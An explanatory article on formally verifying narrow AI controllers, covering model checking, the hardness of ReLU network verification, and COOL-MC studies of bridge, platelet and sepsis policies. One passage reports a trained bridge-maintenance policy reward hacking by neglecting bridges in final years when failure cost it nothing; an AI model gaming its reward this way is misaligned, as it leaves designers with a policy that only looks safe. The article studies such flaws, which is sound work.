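# Formal verification of narrow AI controllers in safety-critical systems

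## What a proof about a controller states

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. The field grew out of work on computer hardware and software. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and separately Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed model checking, in which a program searches the states of a finite model to decide whether the model meets its requirement. Engineers now apply this and related methods to narrow controllers, programs that each do one job, such as running a cooling plant, dosing a drug, ordering blood platelets or scheduling bridge repairs. Many of these jobs are safety-critical, a term that Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) use for systems whose failures can cause loss of life or property.

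A proof about a narrow controller has the same form whether the controller follows rules that people wrote or is a small trained model, usually a neural network. Calling the controller "verified" leaves out most of what the proof assumes.

### The controller and what it acts on

A controller reads measurements and chooses the next action. The environment model is the mathematical description of everything the controller acts on. Disturbances are inputs to this model that the controller doesn't choose, such as the weather or a patient's meals. The closed loop is the controller and the environment model connected so that each action affects the next measurement. The property is the requirement to prove, written in a formal language.

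A thermostat is about the simplest rule-based case. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe one that switches a heater on when the room falls to five degrees below the target and off when it rises to five degrees above. Their equations track the heat flowing into the room and the heat leaking out, and the outside temperature is the disturbance. A natural property would be that the room never gets colder than ten degrees below the target. The switching rule doesn't guarantee this on its own: on a cold enough night the heater can run without a break while the room goes on cooling. Any proof therefore has to name the range of outside temperatures that it covers. (Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan keep a "plant model" for the physical parts separate from an "environment model" for outside influences. The wider sense of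 environment model takes in both.)

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained and then verified a neural-network controller that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets keep for about five days, so a blood bank that orders too many throws some away, and one that orders too few may have none for a bleeding patient. The controller's inputs are the day of the week, the pending orders and the number of units in stock at each remaining shelf life, and its output is the size of the next order. Daily demand is the disturbance. Gross trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error to reduce its penalty, and penalized a unit of shortage five times as heavily as a unit of waste. But a low average penalty isn't a safety requirement. One of Gross's example properties is that the probability of a stockout stays under 5%. For the trained controller, the computed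 probability of running out within 200 steps is 2.9%.

### The claim in symbols

Write x(t) for the state of the environment model at step t, c for the controller and w(t) for the disturbance. The closed loop is then one equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(x(t)), w(t))

The function f is the environment model. It takes the current state, the controller's action in that state and the current disturbance, and gives the next state. Three sets complete the claim: the allowed starting states X₀, the allowed disturbances W, and the unsafe states U. Closed-loop safety is the statement that

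for every x(0) in X₀, every sequence w(0), w(1), w(2), … drawn from W, and every t ≥ 0, the state x(t) is not in U.

In words, a run that starts in an allowed state under an allowed disturbance never enters the unsafe set. Many proofs cover only a fixed number of steps, so they replace "every t ≥ 0" with "every t up to T".

People choose f, X₀, W and U, and the proof takes all four as given. Narrowing W makes the theorem easier to prove but less useful, even though the controller stays the same.

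### A tank with six levels

Suppose a tank has levels 0 to 5. Level 0 is dry and level 5 overflows, so U = {0, 5}. Demand removes 0 or 1 unit in each step, so W = {0, 1}. The controller makes the pump add 2 units if the level is at most 1, and nothing otherwise. The tank starts at level 2.

The proof is a search for the reachable states, meaning those that the closed loop can enter from the allowed start. From level 2, the pump stays off, so the next level is 2 or 1. From level 1, the pump adds 2, so the next level is 3 or 2. From level 3, the pump stays off, so the next level is 3 or 2. Neither level is new, so the search stops. The reachable states are 1, 2 and 3. None of them is unsafe, so the rule is safe for all time.

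| Level | Pump adds | Next level, demand 0 | Next level, demand 1 | Next level, demand 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The set {1, 2, 3} is an invariant: once the level is inside, no allowed demand takes it out. Invariants explain how a finite amount of checking can settle a question about an unlimited number of steps. (With six levels the search takes a minute by hand, though the number of states grows very fast as a model gains variables.)

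If demand reaches 2, as in the last column, level 2 falls straight to 0 and the tank is dry. The earlier proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this tank because its W left out a demand that occurs. If the pump comes on at level 2 as well as at level 1, levels 1 to 4 form an invariant for demands of 0, 1 and 2, and a new proof succeeds. That proof would not cover a demand of 3, which takes level 3 to 0.

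### Proofs with and without the environment model

Open-loop verification checks only the controller's outputs for given inputs and leaves out f. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes such a property as an implication that if the input lies in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. For the tank, an open-loop property would be "if the level is at most 1, the pump adds 2". The controller satisfies this property even though the tank runs dry under a demand of 2.

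Open-loop properties are often the ones that are practical to prove. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that chooses between going forward, left and right. With an obstacle directly ahead, the network must score left or right above forward for every sensor reading within a stated noise bound. A verifier can check this from the network alone, without a model of the room, and Marzari and colleagues call the tools for such questions the most mature in the field. The result doesn't show that the robot never hits anything, since it might turn left into a wall. More generally, Marzari and colleagues point out that a controller that passes a local check at every step can still reach an unsafe state after many steps, because small errors compound.

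Open-loop properties are usually conditions on the network's outputs, while closed-loop properties are conditions on the states of the system under control (Tran and Xiang, 2020, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*). For example, "the pump adds 2" is a condition on an output, while "the tank is never dry" is a condition on a state. Proving that the tank is never dry requires some account of demand.

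Much of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each layer of these neural networks multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and replaces every negative number with zero, using the function max(0, z). The network is therefore piecewise linear, which means its input space can be divided into regions where the output is a linear function of the input.

The pump rule fits this form. On whole-number levels, 2·max(0, 2 − x) − 2·max(0, 1 − x) equals 2 when x is 0 or 1, and 0 from level 2 upwards. If training had produced this two-unit network and no one had written a rule, the same tank proof would apply, because it depends on the function c, not on where c came from. In real learned controllers, however, c has thousands of such units, and nobody can work out the rule by reading the weights.

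### What a verifier can return

A verifier is the program that attempts the proof. It may return a certificate, a counterexample or "unknown". A certificate means that the property holds for this controller on this environment model. A counterexample is a concrete run or input that breaks the property. For the tank with the larger demand, "start at level 2, demand 2 in the first step" is a complete counterexample that an engineer can replay.

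A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, and a complete one calls every true property true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, *No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). Given enough time, a complete verifier always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Definitions differ slightly on how to treat reported violations. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires counterexamples to be genuine for soundness, whereas Liu and colleagues require this for completeness. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, a sound tool may therefore still report a violation that doesn't exist.

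The tank shows why this happens. Suppose a fast verifier stores only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. After one step from level 2, with demand back at 0 or 1, the level lies between 1 and 2. Over that range the pump adds between 0 and 2. The verifier combines the extremes. The lowest level (1) plus the lowest pump output (0) minus the highest demand (1) gives 0, so the verifier can't rule out a dry tank. But the pump is never off at level 1, so this combination never occurs and the dry tank is a false alarm. The verifier has computed an over-approximation, a set that contains every real behaviour and some impossible ones.

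If the verifier treats level 1 and level 2 separately, the false alarm goes away, because level 1 leads to 2 or 3 and level 2 leads to 1 or 2. Splitting takes time, and on a large network it can take a lot. Many practical tools trade precision against time in this way. An over-approximation can fail to prove a true property, but if it avoids the unsafe set, the real system (as modelled) avoids it too.

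Soundness is also a claim about a verifier's algorithm as designed. The benchmark paper *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that bugs in the code can break the guarantee of a verifier whose design is sound. Szász and colleagues prove that a result that is correct for a network computed in exact arithmetic may fail for the deployed program, which uses rounded arithmetic.

### Why many tests don't add up to a proof

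Testing also starts from a property. Corso and colleagues define a failure as any violation of the specification, and describe the usual practice of running simulations to find disturbances that cause one. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call the systematic version of this search falsification. Verification has to show that every combination of allowed starts and disturbances gives a safe run. Falsification needs only one unsafe run to disprove the property, but if it finds none, even after a million runs, the property remains unproven.

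Over 100 steps, with two possible demands at each step, the tank can face 2¹⁰⁰ different demand sequences, about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. The proof covers all of them with six transitions because it groups runs by the level they have reached, regardless of how they reached it. A neural network with continuous inputs is even harder to test exhaustively because, as Liu and colleagues observe, its inputs are effectively infinite in number and testers can only sample them.

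Sampling supports a statistical claim, which is sometimes enough, but it can easily miss rare failures. If one run in 10,000 ends in an unsafe state, 1,000 independent random tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

Tests have an advantage over proofs because engineers can run them on the real equipment. A month of operating the actual tank might well have revealed a demand of 2, which a proof on the model with W = {0, 1} could not do because the model excludes that value. For some systems, real tests are dangerous or unethical, such as experimenting on patients to find the limits of an insulin pump, so both tests and proofs have to rely on a model.

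### When the claim is a probability

For a blood bank, the useful claim is that blood runs out under the controller with at most some stated probability. The claim that it never runs out is usually false, because demand on a very bad day can exceed any sensible stock. Proving the useful claim requires a probabilistic model.

A Markov decision process is such a model. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Here is a made-up example with three stock levels. Once the stock is empty, the model stays in that state.

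| Stock today | Action | Ample tomorrow | Low tomorrow | Empty tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | Order | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ample | Wait | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Low | Order | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Low | Wait | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model alone does not give a single probability of running out, because it does not specify which action the controller takes in each state. A policy is the rule that specifies this, for instance "wait when ample, order when low". Fixing this policy and deleting the rows it never uses leaves the induced Markov chain. From ample, the chain stays in ample with probability 0.8 and moves to low with probability 0.2. From low, it moves to ample with probability 0.9 and to empty with probability 0.1.

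A reachability probability is the chance that the chain ever enters a given set of states, perhaps within a step limit. Starting from ample, the stock can run out within three steps in two ways. It can go from ample to low to empty, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or it can stay ample for one day first, with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016. The total is 3.6%. If the policy also waits when stock is low, the same calculation gives 23%.

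Gross's figure of 2.9% means little without its limit of 200 steps. With no limit, the policy that orders when stock is low runs out with probability 1, because the chain keeps returning to the low state and each visit carries a one-in-ten risk. The choice of property also matters. A policy that orders every day never leaves the ample state, so its stockout probability is zero, but a real blood bank that followed it would throw platelets away. Gross checked for this separately and found a 1.1% probability that the stock fills up within the same 200 steps.

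*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same construction to a learned policy for treating sepsis. In a second paper titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a controller to schedule maintenance for three bridges and used the construction to compute a 3.55% probability that at least one of them fails within 20 years. Gross cautions that the model's deterioration rates and transition probabilities are artificial. The 3.55% is therefore a property of the induced Markov chain, not a forecast for any actual bridge.

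## Theorems on how cost grows with the state space

The proof for the tank took only six transitions because the tank has one variable with six levels. Two such tanks have 36 combinations of levels, since every level of one can occur with every level of the other, and three tanks have 216. In general, n components with k possible values each have kⁿ joint states, which make up the state space. Researchers call this growth the state explosion problem (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem*, 2012).

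Twenty valves with four positions each have 4²⁰ states, or about 1.1 × 10¹². If an engineer divides the ranges of six continuous variables, such as temperatures and flows, into 100 cells each, the grid has 100⁶ = 10¹² cells. Halving the cell width for every variable multiplies that number by 64.

A search has to remember which states it has already visited, and the most frugal record is one bit per state.

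| Valves | States | Memory at one bit per state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 131 kilobytes |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 137 gigabytes |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 144 petabytes |

A large server can hold 137 gigabytes in memory, but a search that handles a million states per second would need almost 13 days to cover all the states. Storing each state in full, at two bits per valve, takes 40 times as much memory, about 5.5 terabytes.

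The property being checked can also enlarge the model. To check that no valve moves more than three times in an hour, for example, the verifier has to count past moves, and that count becomes another component of the model. Marzari and colleagues warn that combining a model with its property in this way can make it exponentially larger.

All these figures are upper limits. The tank reached only three of its six levels, and a real closed loop may reach only a tiny fraction of its state space. That fraction is usually hard to know before running the search.

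### Reductions that depend on regularity

Model checkers avoid listing states one by one when they can. A binary decision diagram stores a whole set of states as a flow chart of yes/no questions about the bits of a state, merging branches that would continue in the same way. For example, the set of states in which none of the twenty valves is in position 3 has 3²⁰ members, about 3.5 billion, but its diagram needs only 40 questions, two per valve, because the questions about the next valve are the same for every allowed position of the earlier ones. The model checker computes the successors of the entire set in one operation, and stops when the set no longer grows.

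The chart is no longer small when it has to keep a record of many earlier results. Suppose the set contains the states in which valve 1 matches valve 11, valve 2 matches valve 12, and so on. If the chart tests valves 1 to 10 first, it needs a separate branch for each of their 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million. If it tests the valves in matching pairs, fewer than a hundred tests are enough. The chart's size therefore depends heavily on the order of the tests, and for some functions every order gives an exponentially large chart. Integer multiplication is the standard example.

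Partial order reduction uses the fact that independent actions give the same result in any order. If ten valves each close once, at unrelated moments, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, which pass through 1,024 different states. When the order doesn't affect the property, the search can follow a single order through 11 states. This shortcut fails if the valves affect each other, for instance through the pressure in a shared pipe, or if the property concerns the intermediate states. Partial order reduction also helps little with many narrow controllers, because in a closed loop that advances step by step, all the variables change together, which leaves no separate actions to reorder.

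Symmetry reduction treats states as equivalent if they differ only by swapping identical components. With twenty interchangeable four-position valves, only the number of valves in each position matters, so 1.1 trillion states shrink to 1,771. *Model Repair via Symmetry* (2022) describes how a model checker can build the smaller model directly from the program, without constructing the larger one. For fully interchangeable valves, the model checker can test whether two states are equivalent by sorting the positions. For more complicated symmetries, the test is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same shape (*Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries* (2010)), a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

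Symmetry breaks easily in real plants, for example when one valve sits at the end of a longer pipe or the property mentions valve 7 by name. A trained controller can break it even in a symmetric plant. Training usually gives each input its own weights, so the network reacts differently when two identical valves trade places.

### Why ReLU networks are hard in the worst case

The number of cases in a learned controller grows exponentially with its number of ReLU neurons, even before anyone connects it to an environment model. Each ReLU neuron is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero, so n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Once a verifier fixes the case for every neuron, the whole network is a single linear function. The verifier then has a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the number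 of steps grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size.

This only shows that the obvious method is slow. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave a proof that the problem itself is hard: deciding whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe that none exists. (A certificate requires the opposite answer, that no bad input exists, so verification proper is "coNP-complete".)

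The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. In the problem called 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single neuron can then evaluate the clause "a or b or c":

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT formula whose variables are each 0 or 1. For a clause "a or b or c", the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. In clauses that contain "not c", c is replaced with 1 − c. The network outputs the sum of these values over all clauses, and the forbidden output is the total number of clauses. An input that produces the forbidden output exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

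Network inputs are real numbers, though, so the proof has to exclude values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues added the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input x, with ε a very small number, and required its value to lie between 0 and ε. At x = 0.5 the expression is 0, which meets the requirement, so 0.5 is not excluded. Requiring the value to be exactly ε leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this part of the proof and supplied a missing argument that a bad input never needs too many digits to write down, so the theorem still holds. It also showed that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

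*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hard cases do not depend on weights having exactly the right values, so a little noise would not remove them. Its author used language models substantially to explore the proofs, and the argument is too recent to rely on much yet.

### Why a small controller can still be easy

NP-completeness is a worst-case result over all networks, so it doesn't show that a particular controller is hard to verify. The number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of that difficulty.

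In the two-neuron pump rule, 2·max(0, 2 − x) − 2·max(0, 1 − x), only three of the four combinations of active and inactive neurons can occur. Both neurons are active below level 1, only the left one is active between 1 and 2, and neither is active above 2.

When a network has few inputs, most combinations of on and off neurons are impossible. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and m lines divide a plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. For 300 neurons, that is at most 45,151 regions, compared with 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable combinations. An ordinary computer can solve one small linear program for each region.

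*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons, a verifier can go through all the regions in time of about nʰᵈ times a polynomial in the size of the description, which is polynomial if d and h are fixed. The paper also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of 3-SAT is true.

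Depth matters as well as the number of inputs. According to Froese and colleagues, the problem is NP-hard again with a single input if depth is unlimited. Each added layer can double the number of linear regions. For example, the function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it again to the result gives two peaks, a third application gives four, and twenty applications give over a million linear regions from 40 neurons.

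For medium-sized networks the formula gives little comfort. Katz and colleagues tested 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons in six hidden layers. With 50 neurons per layer, nʰᵈ is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Yet their verifier, Reluplex, proved for 42 of the networks that they never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It split neurons into their two cases 52,080 times in total, about 1,240 times per network. Reluplex splits a neuron only when it has to, and often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others. (Later tools refine this splitting under the name branch and bound.)

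The same program timed out on another network of the same size. There it was checking that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, a property that covered nearly the whole range of inputs. So the difficulty depends on the property and the input region, as well as on the network. An engineer can't use a worst-case theorem to predict whether a particular problem will be easy or hard.

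### Bounded and unbounded time

The ReLU theorem covers one pass through the network. For a closed loop over T steps, a verifier can write out T copies of the controller and the environment model, each feeding the next, and treat them as one large problem. If the environment model is also piecewise linear, the number of cases is still finite, but 20 steps of a 300-neuron controller involve 6,000 neurons. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses this method and another that needs less computation, which handles a few steps at a time and passes a set of possible states to the next stage. Over-approximation can accumulate across these stages. Both methods provide guarantees only up to step T.

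For a model with finitely many states, the search still ends in principle when the time limit is removed, because it eventually runs out of new states, as it did for the tank. When the variables are real numbers, it may never run out. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that it is then undecidable whether a closed loop ever reaches the target set, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every system.

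Their proof uses a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two whole-number counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever stop. Schilling and Zimmermann turn any such machine into a ReLU network whose three inputs are the line number and the two counters, and whose three outputs are their next values. The environment model returns the outputs as the next inputs. Running the loop therefore runs the machine, and a general algorithm for deciding reachability would also decide whether the machine stops. This makes reachability undecidable even with only three inputs, although having few inputs helps greatly when verifying a single pass.

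The construction needs counters that can grow without limit. A real tank has a top, and a digital controller stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a fully digital model has finitely many states, even if there are far too many to search. Undecidability also doesn't rule out a proof for a particular controller. The invariant {1, 2, 3} proved the tank safe for all time, and machine-checked proofs of safety over unlimited time also depend on finding an invariant. But the theorem implies that, for any kind of computer-checkable proof, some safe closed loops have no proof of that kind. For some environment models, including those that switch between linear rules, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a step-by-step search will eventually find any violation, though it never ends if the system is safe.

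Similar limits hold without any neural network. A hybrid system combines discrete switches with continuous change, as the thermostat does when its heater turns on and the temperature rises. Reachability for hybrid systems in general is undecidable, and Mitra's *Reachability analysis* gives a proof that again uses two-counter machines. Reachability remains undecidable even when every variable is a stopwatch that either runs at rate 1 or is stopped (*Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012)).

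Reachability is decidable for timed automata, a restricted class. Their continuous variables are all clocks that run at the same speed and never pause, though a switch can reset them to zero. *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) extends this result to initialized rectangular automata. Each variable in these automata changes at a rate within a fixed interval, such as 1 to 2 units per minute, and must restart from a newly set value whenever that interval changes. The paper's algorithm needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

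The restart rule suits a drug pump's lockout timer much better than it suits room temperature. When the heater switches off, the temperature starts changing at a different rate but continues from its current value. Even a thermostat model with just one interval of rates for heating and another for cooling therefore falls outside the class.

A time limit does not always make reachability decidable for hybrid systems. For rectangular automata without the restart rule, *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that reachability within a fixed time is decidable if no variable can decrease, but undecidable if variables can both rise and fall. The difficulty arises because a mathematical model can switch any number of times in one minute. A digital controller that acts once per second can switch at most 60 times in that minute, and if the environment model has a similar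 limit, the verifier again has only finitely many switching sequences to check.

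## Exact results from enumerating every reachable state

When the environment model has finitely many states, a verifier can run the neural network once in every state that the closed loop can reach and record the action, without analysing the network's internals. The NP-completeness theorem for ReLU networks is no obstacle, because it concerns input ranges that contain infinitely many points. The number of states limits the method, while extra neurons only make each run a little slower.

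The tool COOL-MC, which Gross and three co-authors presented in 2022, works this way. It links reinforcement learning to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic models, and reads the environment model as a list of rules in the PRISM language. Each rule gives a condition, an action, and the possible next states with their probabilities.

### Building the chain

The construction goes as follows:

1. Start from the initial state.
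2. Give the state's variables to the policy and record the action it returns.
3. Find every next state that has a positive probability after that action, and store it with its probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until no new states turn up.

The result is the induced Markov chain. COOL-MC never builds states that can be reached only through actions the policy doesn't choose. It also stops exploring a path once the answer is settled. If the question is whether a bridge ever fails, for example, the search doesn't continue past a failure. The same policy can therefore produce chains of different sizes for different questions.

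Storm then computes the probability of reaching a target, such as an empty stock. Write pₖ(s) for the probability of reaching the target within k steps from state s. This is always 1 if s is a target state. For all other states, p₀(s) is 0 and

pₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all successors s′. In the earlier example with three stock levels and the policy that orders only when stock is low, the probability of running out within two steps is 0.02 from ample and 0.1 from low. Within three steps, it is therefore 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.036 from ample, the same 3.6% as before.

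Each round takes one multiplication per transition. The platelet chain has 41,987 transitions, so 200 steps need about 8.4 million multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. Without a step limit, the formula becomes a system of linear equations with one unknown per state.

For a full Markov decision process, Storm takes the largest or smallest value over the available actions at each state. This gives the highest or lowest probability any policy can achieve, and a policy that achieves it.

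Gross calls the results exact because they cover the whole chain rather than a sample of runs, though Storm usually calculates with rounded numbers, so the last digits can be off. Under the trained bridge policy, the probability that the maintenance budget ever falls to zero is 1.17 × 10⁻⁶. In simulation, this would happen on average once in about 850,000 runs of 20 years each.

### How much a policy shrinks the model

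Gross's three 2026 preprints, on bridges, platelets and sepsis, apply COOL-MC to models of very different shapes.

The bridge model covers three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge starts in condition 7, 8 or 9 on the US National Bridge Inventory scale, which runs from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year, the controller chooses for each bridge between doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units respectively. The bridges share a budget of 10 units that refills every four years. A full budget covers every one of the 64 combinations of actions except replacing all three bridges, which would cost 12 units. The policy is a neural network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons each.

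In the platelet model, one unit stands for four real platelet pools, and the store holds at most 30 units. Daily demand is random, with averages ranging from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. Gross took these averages from data on a regional blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands. The controller can order only on weekdays, and its network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons.

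Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) introduced the sepsis model in *ICU-Sepsis* as a benchmark for reinforcement learning and warned against using it to guide medical practice. According to *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, the model condenses the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients into 716 states, and the encoding adds an initial state. Each clinical state represents a group of similar patients, described by the averages of 47 measurements. An action combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

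| Model | States, full model | States, under policy | Transitions, full model | Transitions, under policy | Result of trained policy | Computed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50,915,203 | 227,468 | 3.55% failure | 0 |
| Platelets | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 | 2.9% stockout | 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sepsis | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 | 87.51% survival | 87.51% |

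Fixing the policy removed transitions in all three studies, but whether it also removes states depends on the model. In the sepsis model, a state has about 49 possible successors even after the policy chooses a treatment, so the chain can still reach every state. But a single ordering rule for platelets produces only a few of the possible mixtures of old and fresh stock.

The number of reachable states also depends on the target. The bridge chain has 27,856 states when the target is a failed bridge, 13,766 when it is a bridge in critical condition, and 5,174 when it is a bridge in poor condition. Bridges become poor before they become critical, so a search for poor condition can stop sooner. The probabilities of reaching the three targets are 3.55%, 11.9% and 36.2%, respectively.

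In the platelet model, a raw count of combinations greatly overstates the number of reachable states. The model's variables are the day of the week (7 values), the stock at each of five ages and the pending order (31 values each), and a marker for whether ordering or demand comes next (2 values). These give 7 × 31⁶ × 2, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁰, combinations, of which only about one in 7,400 is reachable under any policy.

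Much of this gap comes from a rule that an order may not bring the total above 30 units. Six whole numbers, the five stocks and the pending order, can add up to 30 or less in 1,947,792 ways. Multiplying by 14 for the day and the marker gives about 27 million combinations. The ban on weekend orders removes many more. The trained policy reaches 5,209 of the 1.7 million states that remain, or one in 323.

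### Changing the policy and checking again

Building and checking the bridge chain took 51 seconds, so it is practical to alter a policy, rebuild the chain and see how the probabilities change.

Gross disconnected the inputs of the platelet network one at a time. Disconnecting the input for the freshest stock raised the stockout probability more than elevenfold, and disconnecting the input for the second freshest raised it almost tenfold. Disconnecting the pending-order input changed nothing. Gross suggests that the network has learned to infer what it needs from the stock. A simpler explanation is that the previous order has arrived by the time the next one is due and counts as the freshest stock, so the pending-order input adds no information.

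In the bridge study, Gross gave the network a false date, so that every year looked like one of the last four. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. During training, each year without a failure earned up to one point, minus a deduction for maintenance costs. The final year earned nothing whether or not a bridge failed, so the network lost no reward for neglect that caused a failure only in that year. Gross calls the result a form of reward hacking, collecting reward in a way the designer didn't intend. An average training score would not have revealed it. This is probably the most useful finding in the three studies, because a real bridge has to stand beyond year 20.

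Gross takes the tiny probability of an empty budget in the bridge results as evidence of conservative spending. This reading is less convincing, because the low figure is also compatible with a policy that keeps choosing repairs it can't pay for. The network's most common choice, which it makes in a third of the reachable states, costs 4 units. After two such years, only 2 of the 10 units remain, which is too little for a third. When the network picks an action it can't afford, the simulator substitutes the first available action on its list, which is to do nothing. The budget can then stay at 2 units, which never counts as empty.

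The sepsis policy's survival probability equals the best that any policy can achieve in the model; the worst possible policy gives 63.3%. To see which inputs the policy's choices depend on, Gross shuffled the values of one input at a time across states and counted how often the chosen treatment changed. The fluid dose from the previous four hours was the most influential input in 93.4% of states. The network may therefore mostly continue or adjust the last dose, with little dependence on the patient's condition.

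This habit doesn't lower survival in the model, where past doses and the patient's condition are correlated, but it could matter a great deal elsewhere. The verified 87.51% is based on the network's outputs for a few hundred input vectors, each the average of a group of patients. Few real patients match one of those averages exactly, and the result doesn't guarantee which treatment the network would choose for the rest.

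### What the platelet label counts

The 2.9% for platelets is the probability of reaching a state labelled "empty" within 200 steps. The model uses two steps per day, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps cover 100 days. The probability grows by about 11% for every further 25 steps.

"Empty" means that the stock on hand is zero. Suppose the store has 4 units, 10 more are on order, and demand that day is 9. The model serves demand before the order arrives, so the 4 units go out and 5 units of demand, equivalent to 20 real platelet pools, go unmet. The order then brings the stock to 10 in the next state. The chain never visits a state with zero stock, so the label does not register a day when patients went without platelets.

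The store can become "empty" only on a day when nothing is on order, which means a weekend or a weekday when the policy orders nothing. If a policy orders a single unit every weekday, the store is never "empty" from Tuesday to Saturday morning, however much demand goes unmet. The computed optimum of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ has the same weakness, since it shows only that under some policy the store almost never starts a day with no stock.

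The label can also be slightly too strict. If the store has 4 units, nothing is on order and demand is exactly 4, the next state is "empty" even though everyone has received their platelets. But a shortage usually follows, because the next order can't arrive before the next day's demand.

The training penalty doesn't have this flaw because it counts unmet demand directly, but it gives only a rough idea of how common shortages are. The best average penalty during training was about 47 points per 100-day episode. Each missing unit adds five points, so an average episode could have had up to nine units of unmet demand, out of roughly 514 demanded. The probability of at least one shortage in 100 days could therefore be well above 2.9%.

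A better property would be easy to write. The model needs one extra yes/no variable that switches to "yes" whenever demand exceeds the stock on hand, and the property checks whether this ever happens. The extra variable at most doubles the number of states. Storm computed the probability of "empty" correctly, so a better model checker would not have exposed the problem. Someone has to work through a day like the one above and compare it with what "empty" is supposed to mean.

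For the same chain, Gross also asked for the probability that the store becomes empty without first dropping below 5 units. It is 1.5%, about half of the total, so staff who watch for low stock would get no warning in roughly half of the cases that the label catches.

### Why train a policy if the best one can be computed

Storm could enumerate the full model in all three studies, so it could also compute the best policy. For the bridges, the lowest achievable probability is zero for poor condition as well as for failure, so some policy keeps all three bridges out of poor condition for 20 years with certainty, on the same budget. For the platelets, a computed policy is a lookup table with at most 1.7 million entries, which takes up less than two megabytes at one byte per entry. On this evidence, a blood bank with such a model seems to have little reason to use the network.

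The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks because they were trained to balance several goals, while each optimum considers only one. The lowest possible stockout probability ignores waste, and a policy can easily avoid a full store by ordering very little. The platelet network should instead be compared with the policy that minimizes the same combined penalty for shortages and waste, which standard methods can also compute for a model of this size.

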